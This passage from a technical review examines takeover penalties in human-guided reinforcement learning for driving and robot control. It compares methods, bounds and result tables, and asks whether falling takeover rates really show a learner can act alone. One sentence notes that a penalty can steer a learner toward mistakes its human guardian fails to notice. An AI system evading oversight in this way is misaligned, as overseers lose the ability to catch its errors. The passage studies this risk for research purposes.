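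For any switch, the expected rewards of the mixed policy and the guardian satisfy

$$|J(\pi_{\text{mix}})-J(\pi_G)|\ \le\ \frac{(1-\beta)\,R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\;\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\pi_L-\pi_G\rVert_1$$

where $\beta$ is the takeover rate, weighted as before toward states where the two policies differ. A switch based on agreement keeps the last factor small, which ties the mixed policy to the guardian from above as well as below. The value-based switch gives a limit on one side only:

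$$J(\pi_{\text{mix}})\ \ge\ J(\pi_G)-\frac{(1-\beta)\,\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

Here $\beta$ can be read as the ordinary takeover rate. The formula limits how much worse the mixed policy can perform than the guardian, but allows it to perform better.

Both limits are loose at a discount factor of 0.99. The first has the same 10,000 multiplier as Xue and colleagues' limit on reliance, so it hardly proves that an agreement-based switch holds the learner back. With a 5% takeover rate and a threshold of 1.2, the second allows a shortfall of 114 points, more than the total a car would earn at 1 point per step.

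If the switch also counts crashes, at $\eta$ points each, a related limit on crashes allows the mixed policy more of them when it earns more reward. At 10 points per crash, a policy that earns 20 points more than its guardian would be allowed two more crashes for that extra reward. When the switch judges actions by expected reward, the guardian can no longer veto unfamiliar driving, so safety depends on how heavily the designer weighs a crash.

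Xue and colleagues tested the method in MetaDrive with guardians of high, medium and low skill, using four random seeds. Their learner reached a similar return with all three within 200,000 steps, and it outperformed the weaker guardians. Expert-guided policy optimization did much worse with the medium- and low-skill guardians. Their learner's takeover rate also dropped quickly, unlike in expert-guided training.

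In an ablation, Xue and colleagues found that the method's 1-point penalty on the step before each takeover was important for performance. The learner performed poorly in another ablation, which kept the rest of the method but went back to deciding takeovers by comparing actions. A takeover penalty therefore seems compatible with a weak guardian as long as the guardian steps in only when that should help. But deciding takeovers this way requires a task reward, which human-AI copilot optimization and proxy value propagation were designed to avoid.

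### Good timing from a poor driver

RLIF, the 2023 method of Luo and colleagues, needs no task reward and doesn't require the guardian to drive well. The step before a takeover gets a reward of −1 and every other step gets 0. The guardian's driving goes into the replay buffer, but the method doesn't train the learner to imitate it. Luo and colleagues reason that noticing a mistake is often easier than correcting it well.

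An experiment separated the guardian's timing from its driving. The guardian drove using a policy of varying quality, and a separate value function determined when takeovers began. When this function assigned a clearly higher value to the guardian's action than to the learner's, the guardian took over with about 95% probability, and otherwise with about 5%. In a second version, takeovers happened at random.

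In the simulated tasks, a robotic hand rotated a pen and two robots learned to walk and hop. None of the tasks involved driving a car. For walking and hopping, a score of 100 matches a reference expert, while the pen scores are success rates in percent.

| Task | Guardian's own level | RLIF, value-based takeovers | RLIF, random takeovers | HG-DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pen | 90 | 88 | 43 | 73 |
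| | 40 | 81 | 34 | 60 |
| | 10 | 64 | 28 | 29 |
| Walking | 110 | 109 | 107 | 54 |
| | 70 | 100 | 76 | 45 |
| | 20 | 103 | 19 | 12 |
| Hopping | 110 | 109 | 94 | 80 |
| | 40 | 108 | 104 | 41 |
| | 15 | 108 | 75 | 25 |

When takeovers were well timed, the walking and hopping robots did about equally well whether their guardian was excellent or nearly useless. HG-DAgger, which imitates the guardian's corrections, did much worse with worse guardians.

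Learners penalized for random takeovers should learn nothing about which actions are mistakes, yet some scored well, probably because of the data they started with. Luo and colleagues filled the buffer with expert demonstrations, all with a reward of 0, while the learner's own steps sometimes got −1. Even random penalties then make the demonstrated behavior look better than the learner's. The same advantage must have helped the learners with value-based takeovers, so their scores don't come from the penalty alone.

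Another experiment varied the value function that decides when the guardian steps in. With the weakest walking guardian, the score was 103 when the value function came from an excellent policy, 67 when it came from a mediocre one and 34 when it came from a poor one. RLIF can therefore make up for a guardian's bad driving, but not for bad judgement about when to step in.

The theory makes the same distinction. If $V^*$ is the value of the best policy, $V_{\text{ref}}$ that of the policy behind the timing and $V_G$ that of the guardian's driving, the learner's shortfall is at most

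$$\min\{V^*-V_{\text{ref}},\;V^*-V_G\}+\frac{\delta\epsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

Here $\delta$ is the loss in value the guardian tolerates, and $\epsilon$ measures how often the learner's actions differ from those of the two policies. The minimum means the learner is compared with the better of the two policies. The proof assumes that a poor action is more likely than an acceptable one to trigger a takeover. If both triggered takeovers half the time, every policy would receive the same average penalty, so the learner would have no reason to prefer one.

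People supplied the takeovers in two tests on a real robot arm. The arm learned to insert a peg in about 20 minutes, with 100% success in 20 trials, and to unfold a cloth with 95% success. Human timing was evidently good enough for these tasks. Driving is harder to supervise this way, because a car can be on course for a crash well before anything looks wrong.

### Caution

Li and colleagues' copilot learner picked up slow driving and frequent yielding from human corrections, which they list as a limitation of the method. The learner completed about as many drives as ordinary reinforcement learning but earned about 10% less return, and the return included a reward for speed.

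Both the corrections and the penalty can teach the learner to be too cautious. In an invented example, a human brakes unnecessarily 20% of the time when the learner starts to cross a clear junction, but takes over to make it go only 2% of the time when it waits. If the learner accelerates while the human brakes, or the other way round, the cosine penalty is 2. The average penalty is therefore 0.4 for crossing and 0.04 for waiting. With a task reward, the time saved by crossing could make up the difference, but Copilot optimization has no such reward, and many of its human corrections consist of braking.

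A cautious guardian may make few takeovers by the end of training because the learner has become cautious too. A low takeover rate therefore doesn't show whether the learner crosses junctions well or just waits until they are empty. Average speed, waiting time and the share of drives completed within a time limit would show the difference.

### Delay and inattention

Copilot optimization uses the cosine penalty because people react late, and a constant penalty could fall on an action that was already correcting the mistake. RLIF has no such protection. At a discount factor of 0.99, the mistake that led to a takeover five steps later can still receive a value of about −0.95, but every harmless action in between receives nearly the same value. The learner can tell the mistake from the harmless actions only by comparing many drives, including some where those actions weren't followed by a takeover.

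Cai and colleagues' predictive preference learning applies each human correction to four predicted future states, which cover less than half a second at ten steps a second. The learner finds out what to do if its situation gets worse, but if the human should have acted two seconds earlier, it gets no example from that moment.

In *Policy Optimization under Imperfect Human Interactions with Agent-Gated Shared Autonomy* (Xue, An and Yan, 2025), a second program, the gating agent, decides when to request a takeover, so the human no longer chooses the moment. In the main robot experiments, the guardian then drove for four steps.

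After each request for help, a human guardian says whether the request was justified and whether they drove better than in the previous takeover. The comparisons train a model of which driving people prefer. The gating agent learns from that model and from the judgements of its requests, and it requests help when it predicts that a takeover will bring more long-term value than leaving the learner in control. The human doesn't have to react within a fraction of a second, but the method still assumes that these later judgements are accurate.

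The learner receives the same penalty as in RLIF, −1 on the step before each takeover, and doesn't train on the human's actions. The program sets the timing of the penalty, so a slow human reaction can't shift it. Clumsy human driving affects the learner only through the state in which it gets the car back.

Xue, An and Yan compare two simpler gates on a stretch of MetaDrive driving and find a characteristic fault in each. The first was trained to imitate human takeovers, so it reproduced human caution and was likely to request help near a hazard even when the car was safe. The second requested help when the learner's decisions were uncertain. It missed a moment when the car was heading the wrong way, because the learner had been in similar situations before and was no longer uncertain.

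The main driving test used students with little or no experience of the simulator. The researchers added random control delays and sudden increases in speed to imitate remote driving. Each interactive method below had 20,000 steps of driving and three runs.

| Method | Steps needing human attention | Safety cost in training | Success rate alone | Safety cost per test drive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
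| Gate that imitates human takeovers | 9,400 | 66 | 0.00 | 1.92 |
| Proxy value propagation | 20,000 | 64 | 0.17 | 6.05 |
| RLIF | 20,000 | 63 | 0.19 | 3.90 |
| Agent-gated shared autonomy | 7,900 | 51 | 0.40 | 5.78 |

Agent-gated training produced about twice the success rate with well under half the human attention. In a survey, participants rated it much less demanding and less stressful than the two methods that required constant watching. Still, its 40% success rate was low, and its learner had more safety violations per drive than RLIF's, partly because it drove further.

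Proxy value propagation reached 17% here but did far better in Cai and colleagues' experiment after half as many steps. The gap suggests that inexperienced guardians and delayed controls greatly worsen its results, although the studies may differ in other ways.

The same paper also tests RLIF on a simulated running robot that Luo and colleagues had not used. RLIF scored between 12 and 21, while agent-gated training scored between 83 and 90. Xue, An and Yan attribute RLIF's low scores to value functions that timed the takeovers badly. These robot tests used simulated feedback instead of human judgements, so they don't show how well the gate works with people who judge poorly.

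Longer takeovers also lowered the average score. When the guardian took control for ten steps at a time instead of four, the score fell from 94 to 31 for the hopping robot and from 118 to 64 for the walking one.

*UniIntervene++* also penalizes the program that requests assistance, subtracting points for each automated correction of a robot arm and for long stretches of control. It sets aside periods without automated assistance to measure what the robot can do alone. Humans controlled the arm 0.77% of the time, compared with 54% under HIL-SERL, but the 0.77% excludes automated help.

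### Fewer takeovers and more missed errors

Lower takeover rates are good news only if the guardian still catches the learner's mistakes. Let $\kappa$ be the chance, at any step, that the learner does something the human wouldn't want and the human misses it. Let $\epsilon$ be the chance that an action is unwanted when the human is driving, and $\psi$ the takeover rate. The chance of an unwanted action at each step is then at most $\kappa+\epsilon\psi$. Adding up the discounted steps gives a limit on unwanted actions during training:

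$$\frac{\kappa+\epsilon\psi}{1-\gamma}$$

The examples below assume that the human errs on 1% of the steps they drive and that the discount factor is 0.99.

| Situation | Missed errors $\kappa$ | Takeover rate $\psi$ | Limit on unwanted actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 0.001 | 0.40 | 0.5 |
| The learner needs less help | 0.001 | 0.10 | 0.2 |
| The human overlooks more errors | 0.006 | 0.10 | 0.7 |
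| The human stops watching | 0.020 | 0 | 2.0 |

Cutting the takeover rate from 40% to 10% reduces $\epsilon\psi$ by 0.003. If missed errors raise $\kappa$ by more than that, the limit gets worse. With a competent human, $\epsilon$ is small, so even a large fall in the takeover rate can offset only a small rise in $\kappa$.

A takeover penalty acts only on $\psi$. It can lower the takeover rate by improving the learner's driving, or by moving the learner toward mistakes that the guardian doesn't notice, as happened in Saunders and colleagues' *Road Runner* experiment. The rate also falls when a human guardian gets tired and stops paying attention.

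Researchers can count takeovers automatically, but not the errors the guardian missed. To estimate $\kappa$, they have to review stretches where the guardian did nothing, or count crashes and near misses separately. In the agent-gated experiment, the training safety cost fell as human attention fell, which is some evidence that the gate wasn't simply letting more mistakes through.

### Takeovers recorded by cars in use

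Supervised cars on public roads produce takeovers without a dedicated training session. Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Improving While Deployed*, trained a driving model on 11,162 such takeovers from production vehicles in Chongqing, Beijing and Shanghai. The model plans directly from camera images and laser measurements. Each recording covers the 30 seconds before and the 30 seconds after the takeover. Most of the takeovers involved navigation, lane changes or obstacles.

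Drivers sometimes took over too late, and sometimes took over when the car's plan was reasonable. A model that imitated the recordings would therefore learn some late reactions and learn to avoid some good maneuvers. Ren and colleagues try to correct the recordings before the model learns from them.

For each moment, the program assembles a set of possible six-second paths. Five of these move the driver's correction earlier, by 0.5 to 2.5 seconds. The others are the recorded path, the model's 32 plans and three random variations of each plan. If the takeover was unnecessary, the right path may be one of the model's plans.

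A separate network scores the paths. It learns mainly by giving a high score to the path closest to what the car actually did, but this counts for only a tenth as much in the six seconds before a takeover. There, a second term lowers the score of the recorded path relative to the alternatives:

$$\log\bigl(1+e^{\,s_{\text{rec}}-\bar s}\bigr)$$

Here $s_{\text{rec}}$ is the score of the recorded path and $\bar s$ is a type of average over the alternatives. The term is about 0.69 when the two are equal and 0.13 when the recorded path scores 2 points lower.

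This term is an indirect takeover penalty. The driving model gets no negative reward for a takeover and isn't trained to minimize takeovers. Instead, the scoring network gives a lower score to the recorded path, which combines the model's driving before the takeover with the human's driving after it. When the human corrects a mistake late, the penalty therefore lowers the score of both the mistake and the correction. After an unnecessary takeover, the model's own plan can still score highest, because the car never finished it and the penalty doesn't target it specifically.

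In the six seconds before a takeover, the program replaces the recorded path if another path scores more than 0.1 points higher. This happened in about 34% of cases. The driving model then learns to imitate the resulting paths.

Ren and colleagues tested it in simulations reconstructed from takeovers that they had kept out of training:

| Situation | Original model | Imitating the recordings | Imitating corrected paths |
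|---|---|---|---|
| Another car cuts in | 86.9% | 84.9% | 92.7% |
| Passing an obstacle with oncoming traffic | 40.8% | 38.8% | 51.0% |
| Unprotected left turn | 42.6% | 63.8% | 72.3% |
| All 587 test cases | 70.9% | 75.3% | 81.6% |

Imitating the raw recordings helped overall but slightly lowered success in two kinds of situation, as one would expect if some of the takeovers were poor examples. The correction helped only when it reached far enough back. Overall success was 75.3% with a single half-second shift and 81.5% with all five shifts.

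Ren and colleagues also trained the scoring network without the penalty term. This version succeeded in 77.2% of the 591 cases, compared with 81.4% for the full method, a difference of about 25 cases. A version that treated the recorded takeover path as a good example succeeded in 76.3%. These comparisons isolate the effect of the penalty better than most of the driving studies do, but the paper doesn't report repeated training runs.

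Other methods use takeovers from real roads mainly to find difficult situations. According to Ren and colleagues, DRARL identifies the likely reason for a takeover, generates similar scenes in simulation and trains the car on them. This avoids copying a late human response, but the result depends on how realistic the simulation is.

In Ren and colleagues' simulated tests, the other vehicles follow their recorded paths and don't react to the car. A maneuver that would make another driver brake can therefore look like a collision, and the tests can't show whether the car forces others to slow down. The study also doesn't measure whether drivers take over less often once the updated model is on the road.

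## Whether fewer takeovers mean the learner can drive alone

A falling takeover rate does not show what a learner could do with nobody there to take over, though researchers often treat it as evidence of growing independence. In *ARMADA* (2025), a study of robots that share control with a human, the takeover rate fell by 23 percentage points over two rounds of retraining, compared with 9 points for an earlier system called Sirius. But the *ARMADA* robots needed more help than Sirius at the start, so their rate had further to fall.

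### What each measure counts

The takeover rate is the takeover frequency multiplied by the average length of a takeover, so the rate and the frequency can move in opposite directions. An experiment in *AURA* shows this. The researchers ran navigation software for sidewalk robots on recorded video, and an automated judge marked each frame where a human would need to take over because the planned path ran into an obstacle or clearly left the route a human had driven. The researchers then assumed different lengths for each takeover. They used MBRA, an older navigation program, for comparison.

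| Length of each takeover | MBRA: takeover rate | MBRA: takeovers per minute | AURA: takeover rate | AURA: takeovers per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 seconds | 15% | 45 | 6% | 18 |
| 1 second | 31% | 18 | 15% | 9 |
| 2 seconds | 42% | 13 | 22% | 7 |
| 3 seconds | 48% | 10 | 28% | 6 |

The software is the same in every row. When takeovers are longer, the human drives three to five times as much but takes over far less often, because one long takeover covers several moments that would each have triggered a short one. Neither program had a takeover penalty.

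With human guardians, the length of a takeover also depends on habit. *AutoIntervene* (2026), a paper on robot manipulation, points out that a person who hands back control by pressing a button may keep it well after the robot has recovered. The takeover rate then includes driving that the learner could have done itself.

The summed penalty is even harder to interpret. In copilot optimization, ten takeovers with a cosine penalty of 0.6 each add up to 6. If the learner's actions become more like the human's and the average penalty falls to 0.2, the sum drops to 2, even though the human still takes over ten times. The sum also falls if drives end early.

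None of these measures shows how well the learner drives alone, and neither does success with a guardian present. *AURA* tested four navigation systems on real sidewalks with a human who could rescue the robot whenever necessary, so every system could complete every route.

A simple model shows how takeovers might relate to driving alone. Suppose a drive has $f$ takeovers on average, and a share $q$ of them prevent a failure that would have ended the drive. If these failures occur independently and at a steady rate, the learner's chance of finishing alone is

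$$e^{-qf}$$

| Takeovers per drive | Success alone if all were needed | Success alone if half were needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1% | 8% |
| 2 | 14% | 37% |
| 0.5 | 61% | 78% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 95% |

Cutting takeovers from five per drive to two is a 60% reduction, but the learner still fails most drives alone. The model also overestimates how well the learner drives alone, because it leaves out errors that the guardian missed and situations that the learner never had to handle.

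The share $q$ is rarely known. Teegavarapu and colleagues had eight people supervise a simulated robot and used a fully trained policy's value estimates to compare each correction with the robot's own action. The human's action was better in only 52–70% of corrections. People tended to step in when the robot stopped making progress, so some takeovers may reflect impatience more than danger.

### What else lowers takeovers during training

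Peng, Mo and colleagues treat the absence of a takeover as a sign that the learner is doing what the human wants. That requires an attentive human, which they list as an assumption. A guardian may get tired, or may come to trust the learner and wait longer before stepping in. According to *UniIntervene++*, Sirius uses takeovers as evidence of how much the human trusts the robot. Takeovers can also get shorter because the guardian has learned the controls and recovers the car faster.

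Takeovers also fall for reasons unrelated to the guardian. The roads may get easier, or the car may slow down so much that little can go wrong. *Human-Aware Agentic Driving* (2026) raises a similar concern about software that prompts human drivers. The prompts may seem to help only because the software issued them in easier situations or to more responsive people. The paper recommends recording how the software chose each intervention, including when it chose to do nothing.

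The driving studies control for some of these causes. Li and colleagues kept sessions to about an hour, followed by at least three hours of rest, as did Peng, Mo and colleagues. Peng, Mo and colleagues also had participants complete at least ten successful practice drives in each environment, and randomized the order of methods, tasks and control devices. This should keep practice from favoring one method, but a person can still get used to a particular learner during a session, which could produce a falling takeover curve by itself.

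MetaDrive randomizes its roads and traffic, so a drop in takeovers is unlikely to come from scenes getting steadily easier. Testing the learner alone shows whether it avoids takeovers by barely moving, since it then won't reach its destination. None of the human studies measures trust separately. An automated guardian with a fixed rule for taking over isn't affected by fatigue, trust or practice, but using one leaves out what makes human supervision difficult.

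Fatigue can also depend on the learner. Peng, Mo and colleagues asked five college students, all licensed drivers with video game experience, to rate four methods from 1 to 5. A higher score for ease means less stress.

| Method | Takeover penalty | Does what the human intends | Learns and drives well | Ease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | No | 3.0 | 2.2 | 3.2 |
| Intervention-weighted regression | No | 4.0 | 3.7 | 4.5 |
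| Copilot optimization | Yes | 3.0 | 3.3 | 2.3 |
| Proxy value propagation | Yes | 4.8 | 4.8 | 4.7 |

The most and least stressful methods to supervise both penalize takeovers, so jitter is a more likely explanation for the difference in stress than the penalty. Copilot optimization uses a random policy, and participants found noisy, unpredictable driving tiring to watch and correct. When Peng, Mo and colleagues ran saved versions of its learner on a straight road in CARLA, versions from later in training wandered more, which would force a human to step in often.

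With five participants, the small differences in the table mean little. The performance ratings also depend partly on takeovers, because the questionnaire gave "I don't need to take over too much" as an example of good performance.

### Takeovers and success across methods

Peng, Mo and colleagues also measured takeovers and success at driving alone for these four methods. In CARLA, each learner trained for 24,000 steps. In MetaDrive, the published takeover rates for the two imitation methods are 76% and 79%, but these probably include 30,000 steps of demonstrations recorded before training. Li and colleagues' software, which the study used for its MetaDrive baselines, starts both methods with such demonstrations. The table leaves those steps out.

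| Method | Takeover penalty | CARLA: human steps | CARLA: success alone | MetaDrive: takeover rate | MetaDrive: success alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | No | 6,800 | 0.47 | about 43% | 0.05 |
| Intervention-weighted regression | No | 5,700 | 0.60 | about 39% | 0.47 |
| Copilot optimization | Yes | 4,800 | 0.40 | 48% | 0.14 |
| Proxy value propagation | Yes | 6,600 | 0.73 | 37% | 0.86 |

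Copilot optimization used the fewest human steps in CARLA and had the lowest success rate. Proxy value propagation used 1,800 more steps and succeeded almost twice as often. Proxy value propagation without equal sampling used the fewest human steps of all, 2,800, but its success rate was only 33%. In MetaDrive, the four takeover rates differ by at most about 11 points, while success rates range from 5% to 86%.

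Peng, Mo and colleagues trained ten versions, including ablations, with a human guardian in CARLA. Across the ten, the correlation between human steps and success is about −0.2. Excluding the version of proxy value propagation that had a random policy changes it to about +0.2. Most versions had a single run, so neither figure is precise, but human steps poorly predict which learner drives best.

Takeovers also give the learner examples to train on. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Human Driving*, improved an existing driving model in CARLA by training it on human corrections, without a takeover penalty. They varied the maximum number of frames of human intervention. On long routes, the driving score, which combines distance completed with traffic violations, was 27.0 with no intervention, 26.5 with up to 1,500 frames, 30.7 with up to 3,000, 33.9 with up to 4,500 and 35.6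 with no limit. A penalty that reduces takeovers early in training may therefore deprive the learner of useful examples.

The total number of takeovers in a training run also combines early ones, when the learner knows little, with late ones. The takeover rate near the end of training would better indicate independence, provided the guardian is still watching carefully.

### The copilot reruns

The copilot results in these comparisons are far below the original ones. Li and colleagues reported 83% success in MetaDrive after 30,000 steps, with the human driving for 28% of them. Peng, Mo and colleagues reran the method for 40,000 steps with three control devices and tested proxy value propagation with the same devices.

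| Device | Copilot: takeover rate | Copilot: success alone | Proxy value: takeover rate | Proxy value: success alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering wheel | 53% | 0.36 | 26% | 0.81 |
| Keyboard | 48% | 0.14 | 37% | 0.86 |
| Gamepad | 71% | 0.00 | 19% | 0.92 |

Peng, Mo and colleagues attribute the differences between devices to extreme actions. People tend to push a gamepad's stick as far as it goes, and copilot optimization doesn't limit the values of those actions. Keyboard presses change the steering in small increments, and a wheel produces the fewest extreme actions. This explanation fits the copilot results, although they appear to come from one run per device. It can't explain the drop from the original 83% to 36%, since both experiments used a wheel.

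The training settings are a more likely explanation. The original experiment used batches of 1,024 steps, while the published settings for the reruns list 128. The reruns also had a learning rate three times higher and a conservative loss temperature of 1 instead of 10. If that temperature multiplies the term that favors the human's action over the learner's, each correction had a tenth as much weight in the reruns. The takeover penalty was the same size in both, so in the reruns it would have been ten times larger relative to a correction, which could have given it too much influence.

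Other explanations are possible, including differences in the human drivers and in the software. Inexperience with the method is an unlikely cause, because Li, Peng and Zhou, who developed copilot optimization, also worked on the reruns. The original result does not look like a fluke either, since both *HAIM-DRL* and *Trustworthy Human-AI Collaboration* report success rates of over 80% for copilot optimization in MetaDrive. The reruns therefore suggest that the method is sensitive to its setup, and they are a weak basis for judging how well its penalty works.

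In another example, Copilot optimization had a lower takeover rate with the keyboard than with the wheel, but its success rate with the keyboard was less than half its success rate with the wheel.

### Counting the effort of watching

Cai and colleagues point out that methods with takeover penalties reduce how often people step in, but that people still have to monitor all of training. To make monitoring easier, Cai and colleagues display the learner's predicted path so that the human can take over before the danger is obvious. Takeover counts from their experiments therefore aren't directly comparable with those from experiments without such a display.

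*Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* introduces a mechanism that lets the learner ask for help, so the guardian can look away between requests. The mechanism reverses the labels of proxy value propagation, giving +1 to learner actions that differ clearly from the guardian's and −1 to the guardian's own actions. A high value means the guardian would probably want to intervene. The labels don't penalize the driving policy, which learns only by imitating the guardian.

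The learner requests help when the value of its proposed action is above the 95th percentile of values on its stored steps, and takes back control once its action is close enough to the guardian's. About 5% of the stored steps exceed the 95th percentile however well the learner drives, so the takeover rate depends partly on the threshold the designer chose.

The study allows each method 2,000 "expert-involved steps", which include steps the expert spends watching as well as driving. A trained policy served as the guardian in MetaDrive, and each method was run five times. Thrifty-DAgger, another method in the table, requests help when the learner's decisions are uncertain.

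| Method | Who starts takeovers | Guardian's driving steps | All steps | Success alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | Guardian | 900 | 2,000 | 0.61 ± 0.07 |
| Proxy value propagation | Guardian | 400 | 2,000 | 0.62 ± 0.06 |
| Thrifty-DAgger | Learner | 2,000 | 9,500 | 0.58 ± 0.03 |
| Adaptive Intervention Mechanism | Learner | 1,900 | 7,700 | 0.82 ± 0.06 |

The Adaptive Intervention Mechanism is almost five times as demanding as proxy value propagation when measured by takeovers, but it requires about the same amount of attention and its learner drives much better. That learner had more practice and more corrections, but Thrifty-DAgger's learner had even more of both and did no better than those trained with methods that need constant watching. The timing of the requests therefore seems to matter.

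The first two rows are the cleanest comparison between a method with a penalty and one without, although the two methods also differ in other ways. Proxy value propagation needed fewer than half as many takeover steps as HG-DAgger, with a guardian that never got tired or more trusting, but its learner drove no better alone. The paper also describes all its interactive baselines as training their policies by imitation, so it is somewhat unclear how it ran proxy value propagation.

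An automated guardian allows one more measure. The researchers recorded what the guardian would have done in every state that called for hard braking or a sharp turn, even while the learner was driving, and counted how often the learner's action differed. This measure doesn't depend on when takeovers happen, but it assumes that the guardian's actions are correct, and the guardian completed only 84% of its own drives.

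### Simulating the drive without the human

Another way to judge a takeover is to estimate what would have happened without it. In *Interactive Double Deep Q-network*, Sygkounas, Athanasiadis and colleagues (2025) trained a car to steer in the AirSim simulator. A human took over every 20,000 steps, so the number of takeovers couldn't show whether the learner was improving. The program combined the values of the human's and the learner's actions and reduced the weight on the human's from 1 to 0 over 80,000 steps. There was no takeover penalty.

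After training, a separate program analyzed the recorded takeovers. One network predicted the next camera image and reward if the learner's action had gone ahead, and another predicted whether the car would have crashed. The program repeated these predictions for four steps, using the learner's choice of action at each one, and compared the predicted total reward with the reward the human had earned.

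In 94.2% of the cases where the human intervened, the program predicted a lower reward for the learner than for the human. In a published example, the human earned 2.22 and the learner would have earned 2.04. But the average prediction error on the training roads was 0.06 per step, so errors in the same direction could add up to 0.24 over four steps, more than the difference of 0.18. The error was twice as large on unfamiliar roads.

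A human who drives slightly better than the learner would win most of these comparisons even if the learner would have been safe, so the result shows that the human usually drove better, but not that the takeovers were necessary. Four steps may also be too few for a mistake to lead to a crash. In a simulator, researchers could avoid the prediction errors by saving the state at each takeover and later letting the learner drive on from there.

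### An experiment to isolate the penalty

Researchers would have to vary the penalty alone to find out what it contributes. For copilot optimization, they would keep the term that favors the human's actions and vary only the weight on predicted takeover penalties, for example 0, 0.1, 1 and 10. The existing ablations without a penalty compare only two settings. For proxy value propagation, researchers would remove the −1 label and keep the +1 label, which none of Peng, Mo and colleagues' ablations does.

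The first stage should use an automated guardian with a fixed switch, so that every learner faces the same standard. At several points in training, the researchers would freeze each learner and test it on the same unseen roads in three ways:

| Test | What happens when the guardian objects | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Guarded | The guardian takes over | Takeover rate, takeover frequency and performance with the guardian |
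| Alone | Nothing, because there is no guardian | Performance alone |
| Silent guardian | The program records the objection and the learner drives on | How many objections come before a real failure |

Subtracting the second result from the first gives reliance, as in the tests of safety filters switched on and off. The third test estimates $q$, the share of takeovers that the learner really needed. Average speed and distance covered would show whether a learner avoids takeovers by hardly moving.

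A takeover penalty lowers the value of certain actions and also changes which situations and corrections end up in the training data. To separate these effects, the researchers could train another learner, without the penalty, on the data a penalized learner collected. They should also compare learners after equal amounts of guardian driving as well as after equal amounts of training, because a learner with fewer takeovers has had fewer chances to learn from the guardian.

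One run per setting would not be enough to compare success rates. If the rates vary by 5 percentage points between runs, as they did in expert-guided policy optimization, an experiment with ten runs per setting could reliably detect a difference of about 6 points between settings. With three runs per setting, it could reliably detect only differences of more than 11 points.

The second stage would measure takeovers by human guardians. These guardians should not have trained the learner or know which version they are supervising. Each would supervise versions from early, middle and late training in random order, so that fatigue, practice and growing trust are not mistaken for progress by the learner. Other people would review the recordings for errors that the guardian missed.
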